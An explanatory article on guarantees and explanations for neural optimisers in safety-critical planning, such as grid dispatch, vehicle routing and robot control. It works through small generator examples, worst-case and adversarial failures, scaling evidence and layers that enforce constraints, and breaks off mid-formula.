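# Guarantees and explanations for neural optimisers in safety-critical planning

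## What is a neural optimiser, and what must a safe plan guarantee?

Grid operators, delivery firms and robot makers repeatedly face nearly the same planning problems, such as how much each power station should produce for the next five minutes, in what order a van should visit its customers, or how a robot arm should move. The standard tool is a solver, a program that searches the possible plans and, where it can, proves that no better plan exists. On large problems, this search can take minutes or hours. A neural optimiser is a trained neural network that outputs a plan without searching, often within milliseconds.

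The network outputs a set of numbers without a proof. An operator cannot tell from those numbers whether the plan breaks a rule, costs twice what it should, or will go wrong halfway through. In safety-critical planning, a bad plan can overload a power line or strand a vehicle, so people want both guarantees and explanations. Each of these terms has several meanings.

### From a solver to a network

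A parametric optimisation problem is a family of problems that share one form and differ only in their data. Write x for the data of one instance (today's demand, say), y for the decision, c(x, y) for the cost of that decision and g(x, y) ≤ 0 for the constraints. The task is then:

minimise c(x, y) over y, subject to g(x, y) ≤ 0.

Each entry of g is one rule. For example, "Generator A gives at most 80 MW" becomes A − 80 ≤ 0. An equality rule becomes two inequalities, one in each direction. A decision is feasible if it satisfies every hard constraint of the stated problem, and y*(x) is a best feasible decision. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) writes the inequalities as g ≥ 0 and lists equalities separately, but the two forms are equivalent.

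The best decision y*(x) depends on x, so the family defines a function from data to best decisions. A solver computes this function's value from scratch for each x. A network can learn to approximate the whole function, and Van Hentenryck describes two ways to train it. In supervised learning, a solver first solves thousands of sample instances, and training then adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are close to the solver's. Self-supervised learning needs no solved examples. The cost function is a known formula, so training can reduce the average cost of the network's outputs directly, as long as something else keeps those outputs feasible. This is usually a repair layer, a final computation that moves a raw output into the feasible set. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) lists three aims for the learned function: low cost, satisfied constraints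 and fast computation. Only the speed comes from the design, so on an input outside the training data the network's output may have a high cost or violate the constraints.

On a test grid with 30,000 nodes, the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds on average to solve one dispatch problem, while Van Hentenryck's network took about 12 milliseconds for a batch of 256. The network ran on a graphics processor and Gurobi on an ordinary one, so part of the speedup comes from the hardware. Much of the remaining work is done before the network is used. Solving the 50,000 sample instances for that grid took 66 hours of solver time on a single thread. Self-supervised training doesn't need those solutions and took under an hour.

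### Two generators

A small example grid has two generators and must meet a demand of 100 MW for one hour. Generator A costs 10 per MWh and generator B costs 30, and each can produce at most 80 MW. The input x is the demand d, y is the pair of outputs (A, B), and the cost is 10A + 30B. The constraints require that A + B = d and that both outputs lie between 0 and 80. Each megawatt moved from B to A saves 20, so the best plan sets A = 80 and B = 20, at a cost of 800 + 600 = 1,400.

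The same reasoning gives the best plan for any demand d. Up to 80 MW, A supplies everything. Between 80 and 160 MW, A stays at 80 and B supplies d − 80. Above 160 MW, no feasible plan exists. A network that replaced the solver here would have to reproduce each generator's output as a function of demand, which is a line with one bend at 80 MW. If costs and constraints are linear, the best plan for a real grid is a function of the same general kind, with thousands of inputs and many bends.

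### Four families

**Optimisation proxies** are neural optimisers for one family of problems that differ only in their input data. Their best-developed use is in power grids. Grid operators in the United States solve a problem called economic dispatch every five minutes. It is a much larger version of the two-generator problem, with limits on power lines and a requirement to hold capacity in reserve. The family of problems can be very narrow. Every instance in Van Hentenryck's training data is the same grid, with total demand scaled by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and a few per cent of noise on each load. He gives the example of a risk dashboard that simulates the coming day thousands of times. Each simulated day contains 288 dispatch problems, which together take a solver about 15 minutes and the proxy about 5 seconds.

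This is still mostly research. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) says that the lack of strong worst-case guarantees has held back widespread adoption. Utilities do use other kinds of AI. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists forecasting demand and ranking maintenance jobs, and RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* adds monitoring transmission lines and isolating faults. At PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, a tool helps staff review applications from new power plants. PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), says in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that nobody there is proposing to let AI run the grid, and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever".

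The closest thing to a proxy in the public programmes of 2026 is a set of models from Brookhaven National Laboratory that predict how a grid will behave without solving each scenario from scratch. According to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, the laboratory's Hendrik Hamann expects them to cut studies for new data-centre connections from months or years to minutes. This estimate comes from the models' developer, in a keynote. Engineers also have time to check the result of a connection study, but hardly any to check a five-minute dispatch.

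**Route builders** construct a route one stop at a time. The network takes the positions of all the stops as input, scores each unvisited stop, adds one to the route, and repeats until none is left. A typical use is planning a parcel van's daily round. The output is an ordering, so it can't be wrong by a small amount, as a power level can. The van either reaches a customer in the promised hour or does not. Route builders are mainly a research subject.

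**Learned motion planners and controllers** output a trajectory or the next control command for a machine. Many of them imitate model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the machine to plan a short sequence of commands, applies only the first, and plans again at the next time step. A robot that needs a new command many times a second may not have time to solve an optimisation problem for each one, but a network can produce the command in a single evaluation. In *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023) reviewed these networks and found that researchers had demonstrated most of them only in simulation. Their review is three years old and leaves out learned planners for road vehicles, so it does not fully describe the field today.

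**Planners that output action lists** include networks trained on one planning task and, more recently, general language models. In December 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to plan two drives of the Mars rover Perseverance. The model received orbital images and terrain slope data and generated waypoints, the fixed points at which the rover takes up new instructions. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the drives, of 210 and 246 metres, as a demonstration and reports that the route was made without input from human route planners. But Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which the model had not received, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor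 more clearly, and the rover drivers split the route more finely there. Two successful drives, made after human correction, are little evidence of how often such plans would fail.

Motion planners and action-list planners both produce a course of action over time, and the term learned planner covers them together.

### Feasible, near the best, safe in execution

Feasibility is the simplest requirement for a plan. A plan is either feasible or not for the stated problem, and for the two-generator grid anyone can check this with one addition and two comparisons.

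A feasible plan can still be a poor one. The optimality gap measures how much worse it is than the best:

gap = (cost of the plan − best cost) / |best cost|.

For a demand of 100 MW, some candidate plans compare as follows.

| A (MW) | B (MW) | Cost | Feasible? | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1,400 | yes | 0% |
| 70 | 30 | 1,600 | yes | 14.3% |
| 20 | 80 | 2,600 | yes | 85.7% |
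| 80 | 19 | 1,370 | no, 1 MW short | none |
| 85 | 15 | 1,300 | no, A above its limit | none |

Both infeasible plans have a lower cost than the best plan. If networks are judged on cost alone, a network can therefore score better by breaking a rule. For this reason, Van Hentenryck adds a penalty for each violation to the cost before comparing networks when some of them violate constraints. A guarantee on the gap takes the form "at most 2% above the best cost". Only a solver could supply the best cost, but a dual bound (a proven limit on how good any solution can be) can be used in its place.

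Safety during execution is harder to define, because conditions can change after the plan is fixed. Demand may rise, a wheel may slip, or a generator may fail. The plan A = 80, B = 20 is feasible and optimal for the stated problem, which does not include failures. But if A fails, B can supply only 80 MW, leaving 20 MW of demand unmet. No other split does better, because neither generator can produce more than 80 MW.

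One remedy is to write them into the problem. Grid operators have a version of dispatch, security-constrained optimal power flow, that requires a plan from which the grid can recover after losing any single generator or line. This makes the problem much larger. On a test grid with 6,515 nodes, Van Hentenryck counts about 130 million constraints, and a specialised solver needed more than two and a half hours on average. For the two generators, the same requirement leaves no feasible plan for any demand above 80 MW.

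A controller that replans at every step can also choose a command that is allowed now but leaves no allowed command for the next step. For example, a car can enter a bend within the speed limit but too fast to brake for whatever is around the corner. Control engineers therefore ask for recursive feasibility, meaning that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will still have one after the controller applies the first command. They also ask for stability, which means roughly that the machine settles where it should and does not swing ever more widely. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues point out that a well-designed model predictive controller has these properties by construction, but a network that imitates it loses them unless its designers take care to preserve them. Proofs for learned controllers often use the reachable set, which is the set of all states the machine can enter from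 given starting states.

A plan's safety can also depend on what other planners do. RAND describes simulations in which a power grid's overall performance began to decline as more operators used AI, because the operators without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. Checking one operator's plan against a fixed model of the grid would miss this effect.

### One input or all of them, certain or probable

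Each of these properties can be guaranteed for one instance or for a set of inputs. Let f be the network. A guarantee for one instance means that g(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for a given input x. A guarantee for a set of inputs X means that g(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in X. We can check by addition whether the plan for 100 MW balances supply and demand, but we cannot check the plans for every demand between 80 and 120 MW this way, because there are infinitely many such demands.

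Typical and worst-case performance differ greatly in practice. Klamkin and colleagues cite earlier work in which proxies with average gaps under 1% had worst-case gaps above 100%, on inputs from the same range as the training data. They conclude that proxies should not have to pass a proof over all inputs before being used, because such proofs take too much computation and are too pessimistic about networks that do well almost everywhere. They would instead check each answer as it appears and pass the poor ones to a conventional solver. The combined system is then safe on every input, even though the network alone is not. This argument is persuasive for a batch of risk simulations, where a few slow instances do no harm. It is weaker when answers must arrive within milliseconds, because no solver could take over in time and a proof made in advance may be the only guarantee available.

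A guarantee can also be certain or probabilistic. Under a probabilistic guarantee, g(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where an engineer chooses the small number δ and the inputs x are drawn from a stated source. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues sort the methods in their review by whether they preserve the controller's guarantees strictly, with some probability, or not at all. Whether 99% is good enough depends on how often the network runs. At 288 dispatches a day, a 1% failure rate means nearly three failed plans daily. For a rover that drives a few times a week, the same rate means a failure every few months, though one failure could end the mission.

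### Three requests for an explanation

Wilden reports that outputs nobody can audit limit the wider use of AI at utilities, and quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A log of inputs and outputs would show what the system had read and done. The question of why is more ambiguous, since it can mean at least three things.

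An operator who has to accept or reject a plan will mostly want to know *why this plan* and *why not another*, which usually means a particular alternative. In the two-generator example, A runs at its limit because it is cheaper, and B covers the remaining 20 MW. The alternative A = 90, B = 10 is impossible because A cannot produce 90 MW, and A = 70, B = 30 would cost 200 more. Both kinds of answer come from the problem itself, so they would be just as true if a solver or a lucky guess had produced the plan.

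*How the network arrived at it* is a question about the computation inside the network. RAND is referring to this question when it warns that, after an AI system makes a harmful decision, there might be no way to understand its reasoning or fix the fault. Investigators and engineers need the answer because it can help them predict what the network will do next time.

Suppose two networks both output A = 80, B = 20 for a demand of 100 MW. The first sets B to any demand above 80 MW, or to zero if there is none, and gives the rest to A. The second always sets A to 80 MW and B to the demand minus 80 MW. Their plans are identical for every demand from 80 to 160 MW, and the same justification fits both. At 60 MW, the first correctly outputs A = 60, B = 0, but the second outputs A = 80, B = −20, which no generator can deliver. Running a test at 60 MW would expose this fault, but a correct explanation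 of the plan for 100 MW would not.

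## Why does a learned optimiser give neither a proof nor a reason?

An exact solver finds the best plan by ruling out all the others, and the record of that work is a proof. To show what the record looks like in a small case, we add a third generator, C, to the two-generator grid and charge a fixed cost for switching a generator on. Demand is again 100 MW.

| Generator | Limit (MW) | Cost per MWh | Cost of switching on |
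|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 300 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 200 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 600 |

Branch and bound, a common exact method, splits the problem into cases and computes for each case a cost that no plan in it can beat. Suppose the solver has already found the plan A = 80, B = 20, which now costs 1,900. It goes through three cases:

- **A is off.** Every megawatt costs at least 20, so the energy alone costs 2,000 or more.
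- **A and C are both on.** Switching them on costs 900 and the cheapest energy costs 1,200, so the total is at least 2,100.
- **A is on and C is off.** A cannot meet the demand alone, so B must run, and the cheapest way to do this is the plan already found.

Every possible plan falls into one of these cases, so no plan costs less than 1,900. The tree of cases and bounds is the proof, and the solver stops when no open case has a bound below the cost of the best plan it has found. If it has to stop early, the bounds still limit how far that plan can be from the best possible one. For example, before the solver splits the plans with A on into two cases, its bound for them is 1,500 (300 to switch on A and 1,200 for energy), so it can already guarantee that its plan costs at most 400, or 27%, more than the best possible plan.

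Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) write in *Hard Instances on Demand* that exact solvers "prove the answers they return". They searched for problems that would slow such solvers down. One of these, a schedule for ten jobs on five machines, took CP Optimizer 238.6 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the hardest of 100,000 random problems. Another solver, CP-SAT, ended without a proof of optimality. So a hard problem makes an exact solver run longer or end without a proof, and the user can see when either happens. A network takes about as long on a hard problem as on an easy one of the same size, and its output doesn't show whether the problem was hard.

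Some classical programs do not supply a proof either. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for learned solvers, classes the leading programs for large routing problems as heuristics, which search for good routes without proving that no better ones exist. A neural route builder often replaces such a heuristic, so its user loses less than a grid operator who replaces an exact solver.

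A proof also doesn't necessarily explain the answer. A reader can see from the three cases above why B runs and C does not, but the tree for a large problem can have millions of cases. A checking program can confirm them all, but a person who asks why the van visits the bakery first would learn only that every other order turned out worse in one case or another.

### Numbers without names

A network computes its output in a forward pass, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. An engineer can record every number along the way. But the solver's figure of 2,000 is a bound on cost because the solver's programmers defined it as one, whereas nobody assigned a meaning to the numbers inside the network. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs had a low loss, and the intermediate values are whatever made that happen.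 The record therefore contains no bound to check and no named quantity to give as a reason. *Fast, Safe, and Perspicuous Run-Time Planning*, Perspicuous Computing's description of a research project on learned action choice, says that the method's speed comes with "severe safety and perspicuity issues".

The training data do not supply reasons either. A solved example pairs a demand with a plan but omits the argument for it, so the network can use any pattern that happens to predict the plan. For instance, rotating a map by 60 degrees does not change its shortest route, yet *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports that rotation changed the optimality gaps of four neural route solvers. Their routes depend partly on the map's orientation, which a user could not have seen from any single route.

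### A low average can hide a bad worst case

Training minimises an average over N sample inputs:

average loss = (1/N) × [loss(x₁) + … + loss(x_N)].

If a network has a gap of 0.5% on 999 inputs and 100% on one, its average gap of 0.6% still looks excellent. Power-grid proxies have shown the same pattern in practice. Inputs outside the training sample add nothing to the training loss, so training does not directly improve the network's results on them. Tests on random inputs also leave out whatever they don't sample, so a simulation can easily miss a rare collision.

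Training is not guaranteed to reach even the lowest possible average loss. It changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the loss a little, and it can end at weights far from the best. *Optimizing Solution-Samplers for Combinatorial Problems* (2023) proves that training succeeds for some simpler models that generate solutions, but notes that no such guarantee is possible for neural networks in general because training them is provably intractable.

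### Best plans can jump

In the two-generator grid, the best plan changes gradually with demand. Switching costs make the best plan jump. When demand is between 80 and 130 MW, A runs at its limit and either B or C supplies the remainder. For a remainder of e MW, B costs 200 + 30e and C costs 600 + 20e, so B is cheaper up to 40 MW and C is cheaper above that. As demand passes 120 MW, the best plan jumps from taking 40 MW from B to taking 40 MW from C.

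A standard network is a continuous function, so its output cannot jump. If the network is right on both sides of 120 MW and meets the demand in between, its output must pass through mixtures such as B = 20, C = 20. This mixture costs 2,900, including the cost of switching on both generators, while the best plan for 120 MW costs 2,500. A larger network can make the transition steeper, so fewer demands get a mixture, but some still will.

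In many problems, the best plan does not jump when the input changes slightly. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (2021) points out that if each input has exactly one best solution, that solution changes continuously with the input, which is why a network can learn it. The argument applies to convex problems, in which any blend of two allowed plans is also allowed and costs no more than the same blend of their costs. For these problems, *Universal Approximation of Parametric Optimization via Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a function made of flat pieces can come as close as desired to a feasible and optimal plan. But a plan that is close to feasible can still slightly exceed a limit. A convex problem can also have several best plans. *Deep Learning the Efficient Frontier of Convex Vector Optimization Problems* (2022) notes that there may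 then be no continuous way to choose among them. In its portfolio example, the network's errors rose sharply as the problem approached that situation.

### Left, right, or into the obstacle

Several equally good plans cause another failure when a network learns from examples. A robot is driving down a corridor with an obstacle 2 metres wide in the middle. It can pass 1.5 metres to the left of the centre line (z = −1.5) or 1.5 metres to the right (z = +1.5). Half of the training examples go left and half go right. If the network outputs z and training uses squared error, the expected loss is:

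½(z + 1.5)² + ½(z − 1.5)² = z² + 2.25.

The loss is lowest at z = 0, the middle of the obstacle. This collision has a loss of 2.25, while each safe path has a loss of 4.5. If 70% of the examples go right, the output with the lowest loss is z = 0.6, which still hits the obstacle. More examples do not help, because they only bring the output closer to the average.

The same difficulty arises in power grids. When dispatch includes the physics of alternating current, one demand can have several solutions. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) argues that a network cannot approximate this map from a demand to a set of solutions, because it gives only one output per input.

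Developers can avoid the averaging by relabelling every example to pass on the left, or by training on the cost of a collision instead of the distance from an example, but a safe path must still jump from one side of the obstacle to the other as the obstacle moves across the corridor. Let the corridor run from z = −2.5 to z = 2.5, and let the obstacle's centre p move from −3 to 3. At p = −3 the robot is to the right of the centre, and at p = 3 it is to the left. If its path changes continuously with p, then at some point in between the robot's position z equals p, and it drives into the centre of the obstacle. Every continuous network that keeps the robot in the corridor has this problem, however developers train it. A network that scores "left" and "right" separately and takes the higher score can avoid the problem, because its output can jump when the higher score changes from one side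 to the other.

### What P ≠ NP rules out

Finding the shortest route through n stops is NP-hard, a term from the study of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a route of at most 50 km?" The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the questions for which an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, here by adding up the distances along a proposed route. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every question in NP. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

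Suppose a polynomial-time procedure could produce, for every n, a network that outputs a shortest route for every map with n stops and distances in whole metres. Running the network would also take polynomial time, and comparing the length of its route with 50 km would answer the question, so P would equal NP. If training could take unlimited time, the slightly weaker conclusion would be that every question in NP has circuits of polynomial size, which theorists also consider very unlikely. Sampling many routes at random probably wouldn't help, since *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (2024) notes that theorists often conjecture that randomness adds nothing to what can be computed in polynomial time.

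People can easily read too much into this argument:

- It concerns all sizes n together. For maps of exactly 100 stops it rules nothing out, because a large enough network could in principle store every answer.
- It implies that some instances defeat the network, but gives no indication of how many, or whether a delivery firm would ever meet one.
- It concerns exact optimality. On a flat map, polynomial-time algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest route. For some other problems, even a rough approximation is NP-hard.
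- It applies only to hard problems. *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation* (2021) describes networks that exactly compute the most that can flow through a network of pipes. Dispatch with linear costs and no switching is also in P.
- It applies to every fast algorithm, including the classical ones. An exact solver avoids it by sometimes taking a very long time.

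Training a network on yes-or-no questions requires correctly labelled examples. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) proves that for an NP-hard problem, no efficient generator of labelled examples can cover every case, assuming that NP ≠ coNP (roughly, that "no" answers do not all have short proofs). If a generator could produce every "no" case, the random numbers that led to a case would be a short proof of its label, since anyone could rerun the generator and check. The examples it does produce form a strictly easier problem. The paper implies that a high test score on such data may reflect only this easier problem, but it makes no claim about what networks can learn.

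### Instances built to make a network fail

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) tested this suspicion in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* by altering problems in such a way that the right answer was still known. They focused on NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Such a formula is a list of clauses like "a or b or not c", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true.

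An attacker who knows a solution to a formula can add or remove terms and keep the formula satisfiable, as long as each clause keeps at least one term that the solution makes true. An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable if the attacker adds clauses, or removes terms without emptying any clause. Geisler and colleagues chose the most damaging alterations using the network's gradients, which show how each small change affects its loss. They changed up to 5% of the terms, or increased the number of clauses by 25%.

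On a set of formulas, half of them satisfiable, NeuroSAT's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 50.0%, the score expected from random guessing. Accuracy was lowest on the satisfiable formulas, at below 20%. Random changes of the same size reduced overall accuracy only to 86.4%.

For route planning, they inserted a new stop between two neighbours on a known shortest tour, positioned so that inserting it anywhere else in the tour would add more distance. This meant the new shortest tour was also known. Five such stops pushed one network's gap above 2% on 20-stop maps, which is much milder damage. But the attack maximised errors in predicting which pairs of stops to connect, rather than tour length, so it may have missed worse cases. It also required access to the network's weights. The results therefore prove that bad inputs exist close to ordinary ones, but don't show how often they occur by chance.

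Newer solvers have similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that balance several aims, such as two measures of travel cost. These networks output a set of alternative plans, which is scored by hypervolume, a measure of how large a range of outcomes the set matches or beats. After three gradient steps on the inputs, the networks' scores were up to 7.09% below those of a classical method. Retraining on the attacked instances helped, cutting one network's gap from 1.40% to 0.06% on maps with clustered stops. Liu and colleagues did not test the retrained networks against a new attack, so the retraining may have protected them only against the old one.

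Ordinary benchmark problems can worsen a learned optimiser's results more than an attacker can. Feng and colleagues tested optimisers on problems from competitions and public libraries, many far larger than the usual training examples. LEHD, a route builder with a published gap of 0.72%, had a gap of 10% on their easier routing problems and 77% on the hard ones, which have between 10,000 and 10 million stops. Their gap cannot exceed 100%, and a run without a valid route counts as 100%, so the averages can combine long routes with failures to find a valid one. The 77% gap is mainly evidence about scale and unfamiliar structure, and is not a reasonable estimate for a van's daily round.

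### Would a larger network or more data help?

The best evidence that larger networks and more training data shrink the average gap comes from Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers*. They trained twelve networks with between 1.3 million and 144 million parameters on random 100-stop maps. Doubling the parameters by adding layers roughly halved the average gap. Doubling the training data cut the gap by about 39% for the deepest network in that test. If these trends continued, average gaps would soon be negligible.

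In *LRM-1B*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much slower progress on a broader task. They trained networks with up to 1.1 billion parameters on 16 kinds of routing problem, and each doubling in size reduced the average gap by only about 5%. At that rate, halving the gap would take a network roughly 36,000 times as large. Their largest network was still 2.9% behind a classical heuristic on random maps with 100 stops. The two groups used different tasks and training methods, so it is unclear which rate would apply to a new application.

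Both rates are averages, and a low average limits how common bad answers can be. If the average gap is 0.01%, at most one instance in 10,000 can have a gap of 100% or more. A network that runs 288 times a day could still produce such a plan about every five weeks, and nobody would know which one it was. The limit also assumes that the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs.

Choosing the right data may matter more than adding data. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, drew their training and test problems from one fixed pool of locations, much as a delivery firm serves the same customers in varying combinations. The networks' performance came closer to that of the classical heuristics and sometimes exceeded it. Thyssens and colleagues argue that no solver can be expected to do well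 on every type of instance, so networks should be judged mainly by how well they fit their own distribution. This is reasonable for comparing networks, but when a firm wins a new group of customers, its problems may fall outside that distribution without the firm noticing.

Some of the causes do not depend on scale. A larger network trained with squared error on the corridor examples would still predict the middle of the obstacle, only more precisely. In Geisler and colleagues' experiment, 10% more ordinary data left NeuroSAT's accuracy under attack at 49.6%, while training on attacked formulas raised it to 54.0%. An increase of 10% is too small to show what a thousandfold increase would do. But even a network that was always right would output only a plan, and its user would need another way to find out that it was right.

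## How can a network be made to respect constraints?

The constraints of a planning problem are known formulas, so a network doesn't have to learn them from examples alone. Engineers can add the formulas to the training loss, build them into the network's output, or repair each plan afterwards. The methods below differ in which constraints they cover, how long they take, and whether the final plan satisfies the constraints exactly or only approximately.

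### Penalties in the loss

The simplest method adds a charge for each violation to the training loss:

loss = cost + λ × (size of the violation)²

A network can be trained with a loss that includes a penalty for violating constraints, multiplied by a weight λ that the engineer chooses. This works for almost any constraint and adds no computing time once the network is in use, but it does not guarantee that the network's outputs will satisfy the constraints.

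With a squared penalty, even a perfectly trained network would violate the constraints. In the two-generator grid with a demand of 100 MW and A at its limit of 80 MW, the loss is 800 + 30B + λ(20 − B)², which is lowest when B is 15/λ MW short of the 20 MW it should supply. At λ = 15, the network would learn to output A = 80, B = 19, leaving 1 MW of demand unmet. A larger λ shrinks the shortfall without removing it, and also makes cost matter less in training. In *Πnet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) tried two penalty weights on a small control problem. Only the larger one enforced the constraints, but it gave worse plans.

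A penalty proportional to the violation avoids this bias. Above 30 per MW, the penalty for a shortfall exceeds the saving, so the loss is lowest at B = 20. Van Hentenryck describes a version that raises λ after each round of training, in proportion to the average remaining violation. In experiments this has reduced violations, sometimes substantially. But the network still approximates the best output, and a total that should be exactly 100 MW may come out as 99.8. In tests he reports on six grids, a plain network trained with penalties balanced supply and demand on 0% of the test inputs.

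### Masking forbidden choices

A route builder scores every possible next stop and turns the scores into probabilities. A mask removes the forbidden stops during this step:

p(i) = m(i) × exp(s(i)) / [m(1) × exp(s(1)) + … + m(n) × exp(s(n))]

Here s(i) is the score of stop i, and m(i) is 1 if the stop is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. A forbidden stop gets a probability of exactly zero, whatever the network's weights are. Masks take little computation, and they can ensure that a van visits each customer once. They can also enforce the van's capacity, because a van with too little on board can go back to the depot and reload.

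The guarantee is exact as long as an allowed choice remains at every step, but deadlines can leave none. Suppose a van leaves the depot at 8:00. A bakery 30 minutes away accepts deliveries until 8:45, and a school 20 minutes away accepts them all morning. The drive between the two takes 40 minutes. A mask that checks only the next stop lets the van go to the school first, arriving at 8:20. The van then cannot reach the bakery before 9:00. Checking one stop further ahead would prevent this mistake, but deciding whether a partial route can still meet all its deadlines is NP-hard in general, so a fast mask cannot catch every dead end unless P = NP.

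### Completing and correcting a plan

If A + B must equal 100, the network only needs to output A, and a subtraction gives B. *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) extends this idea to any set of equalities. For a problem with n decisions and k equalities, the network outputs n − k numbers, and the equalities determine the rest. If the equations are linear, a direct calculation solves them. For the equations that describe alternating current, DC3 uses Newton's method, which solves equations by successive approximation. Training also requires calculating how the values solved for change with the network's output, and the implicit function theorem makes this possible even when there is no formula for the solution.

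Completion can push a decision past its limit. If the network outputs A = 15, then B = 85, which is 5 MW too high. DC3 then takes gradient steps that reduce the squared violation while keeping the total at 100. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives A = 16 and B = 84, and each further step removes a fifth of the remaining excess. After ten steps, the default in DC3, B is still about 0.5 MW above its limit.

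The equalities therefore hold whenever the equation solver succeeds, but the inequalities hold only in the limit of many steps. Donti and colleagues say the correction provably converges for linear constraints. For other constraints, they only expect it to converge, because training with a penalty should leave the completed plan close to feasible. Grontas and colleagues found that DC3's training diverged at the default settings on problems with 1,000 decisions. They had to reduce the step size to 0.00000001 before the network learned anything.

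Completion also requires the network to output the same set of decisions for every instance, as Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023) point out in *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch*. When operators switch generators on or off, or reconfigure the grid, that set may no longer determine the remaining decisions.

### Projecting onto the feasible set

A projection layer replaces the raw output ŷ with the closest feasible plan:

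y = the feasible plan with the smallest ‖y − ŷ‖²

For example, a raw output of A = 70, B = 25 is 5 MW short. The closest feasible plan adds 2.5 MW to each generator, giving (72.5, 27.5) at a cost of 1,550.

Finding the closest plan is itself an optimisation problem. In 2017 Amos and Kolter introduced OptNet, a network layer that solves such problems under linear constraints and passes gradients back through the solution. Later layers extended this to other convex constraints. The result is exact up to the solver's numerical tolerance. However, a solver has to run for every training example and every new plan, which uses up part of the time the network was meant to save.

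Πnet, the layer that Grontas and colleagues built, is a faster solver designed only for projection. It separates the constraints into two sets that are each easy to project onto. One contains the equalities, and the other contains simple shapes such as upper and lower limits. A limit on a combination of decisions, such as the flow on a power line, becomes an equality that defines a new variable and a simple limit on that variable. The layer then repeats three steps:

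1. It projects the current point onto the equalities.
2. It reflects the current point through that projection, pulls the result towards the raw output, and projects it onto the simple limits.
3. It shifts the current point by the difference between the results of the first two steps.

If some plan satisfies the constraints with some margin, the iterations converge to the true projection. In practice, the layer stops after a fixed number of rounds and outputs the latest point from the first step, which satisfies the equalities but may slightly exceed a limit. The method covers linear constraints and several kinds of nonlinear convex constraints.

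### Closed-form repairs

A closed-form repair computes a feasible plan with a fixed formula, so no convergence is involved. Tordesillas, How and Hutter introduced one called RAYEN in 2023. It starts from a fixed point y₀ inside the feasible set and moves towards the raw output until it either arrives or reaches the boundary:

y = y₀ + t × (ŷ − y₀), with t the largest number up to 1 that keeps y feasible.

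For a demand of 100 MW, y₀ could be (50, 50). If the raw output is (90, 10), then t = 0.75 and the plan is (80, 20). RAYEN handles several types of convex constraint and runs quickly, but it needs a compute-intensive preparatory calculation. Grontas and colleagues note that it also can't be applied directly when the constraints change with the input. At a demand of 120 MW, (50, 50) is no longer feasible, so a dispatch network would need a new starting point for each demand.

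*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) uses a related, smooth method that places every output strictly inside the feasible set. The best dispatch has A exactly at its limit, so a network with this layer can get close to that dispatch but cannot output it.

HardNet, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2024, allows linear constraints to change with the input. If the rules are l ≤ My ≤ u, where each row of the matrix M is one rule, the repaired plan is:

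y = ŷ + M⁺ × [max(0, l − Mŷ) − max(0, Mŷ − u)]

The bracket holds the amounts by which the plan falls below or exceeds each rule's limits, and M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, converts these amounts into changes to the plan. The formula is exact if no rule is a combination of the others. This excludes problems with more rules than decisions, such as dispatch, where two generators must satisfy three rules (a range for each and one total). If HardNet's formula enforces only the total, it turns (78, 12) into (83, 17), which puts A above its limit. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* met the same problem with investment portfolios, where each share has a limit and the shares must add up to one. It replaced HardNet's formula with an approximation and added a true projection at test time. For general convex constraints, HardNet has a slower version that contains an optimisation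 solver.

### The proportional response layer

Chen and colleagues designed a formula for the constraints that HardNet's formula cannot handle here, a range for each generator and one total. The network's last step first scales every raw output to lie between zero and the generator's limit. If the total is too low, every generator then increases its output by the same fraction η of its unused capacity:

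η = (demand − total output) / (total capacity − total output)

repaired output = raw output + η × (limit − raw output)

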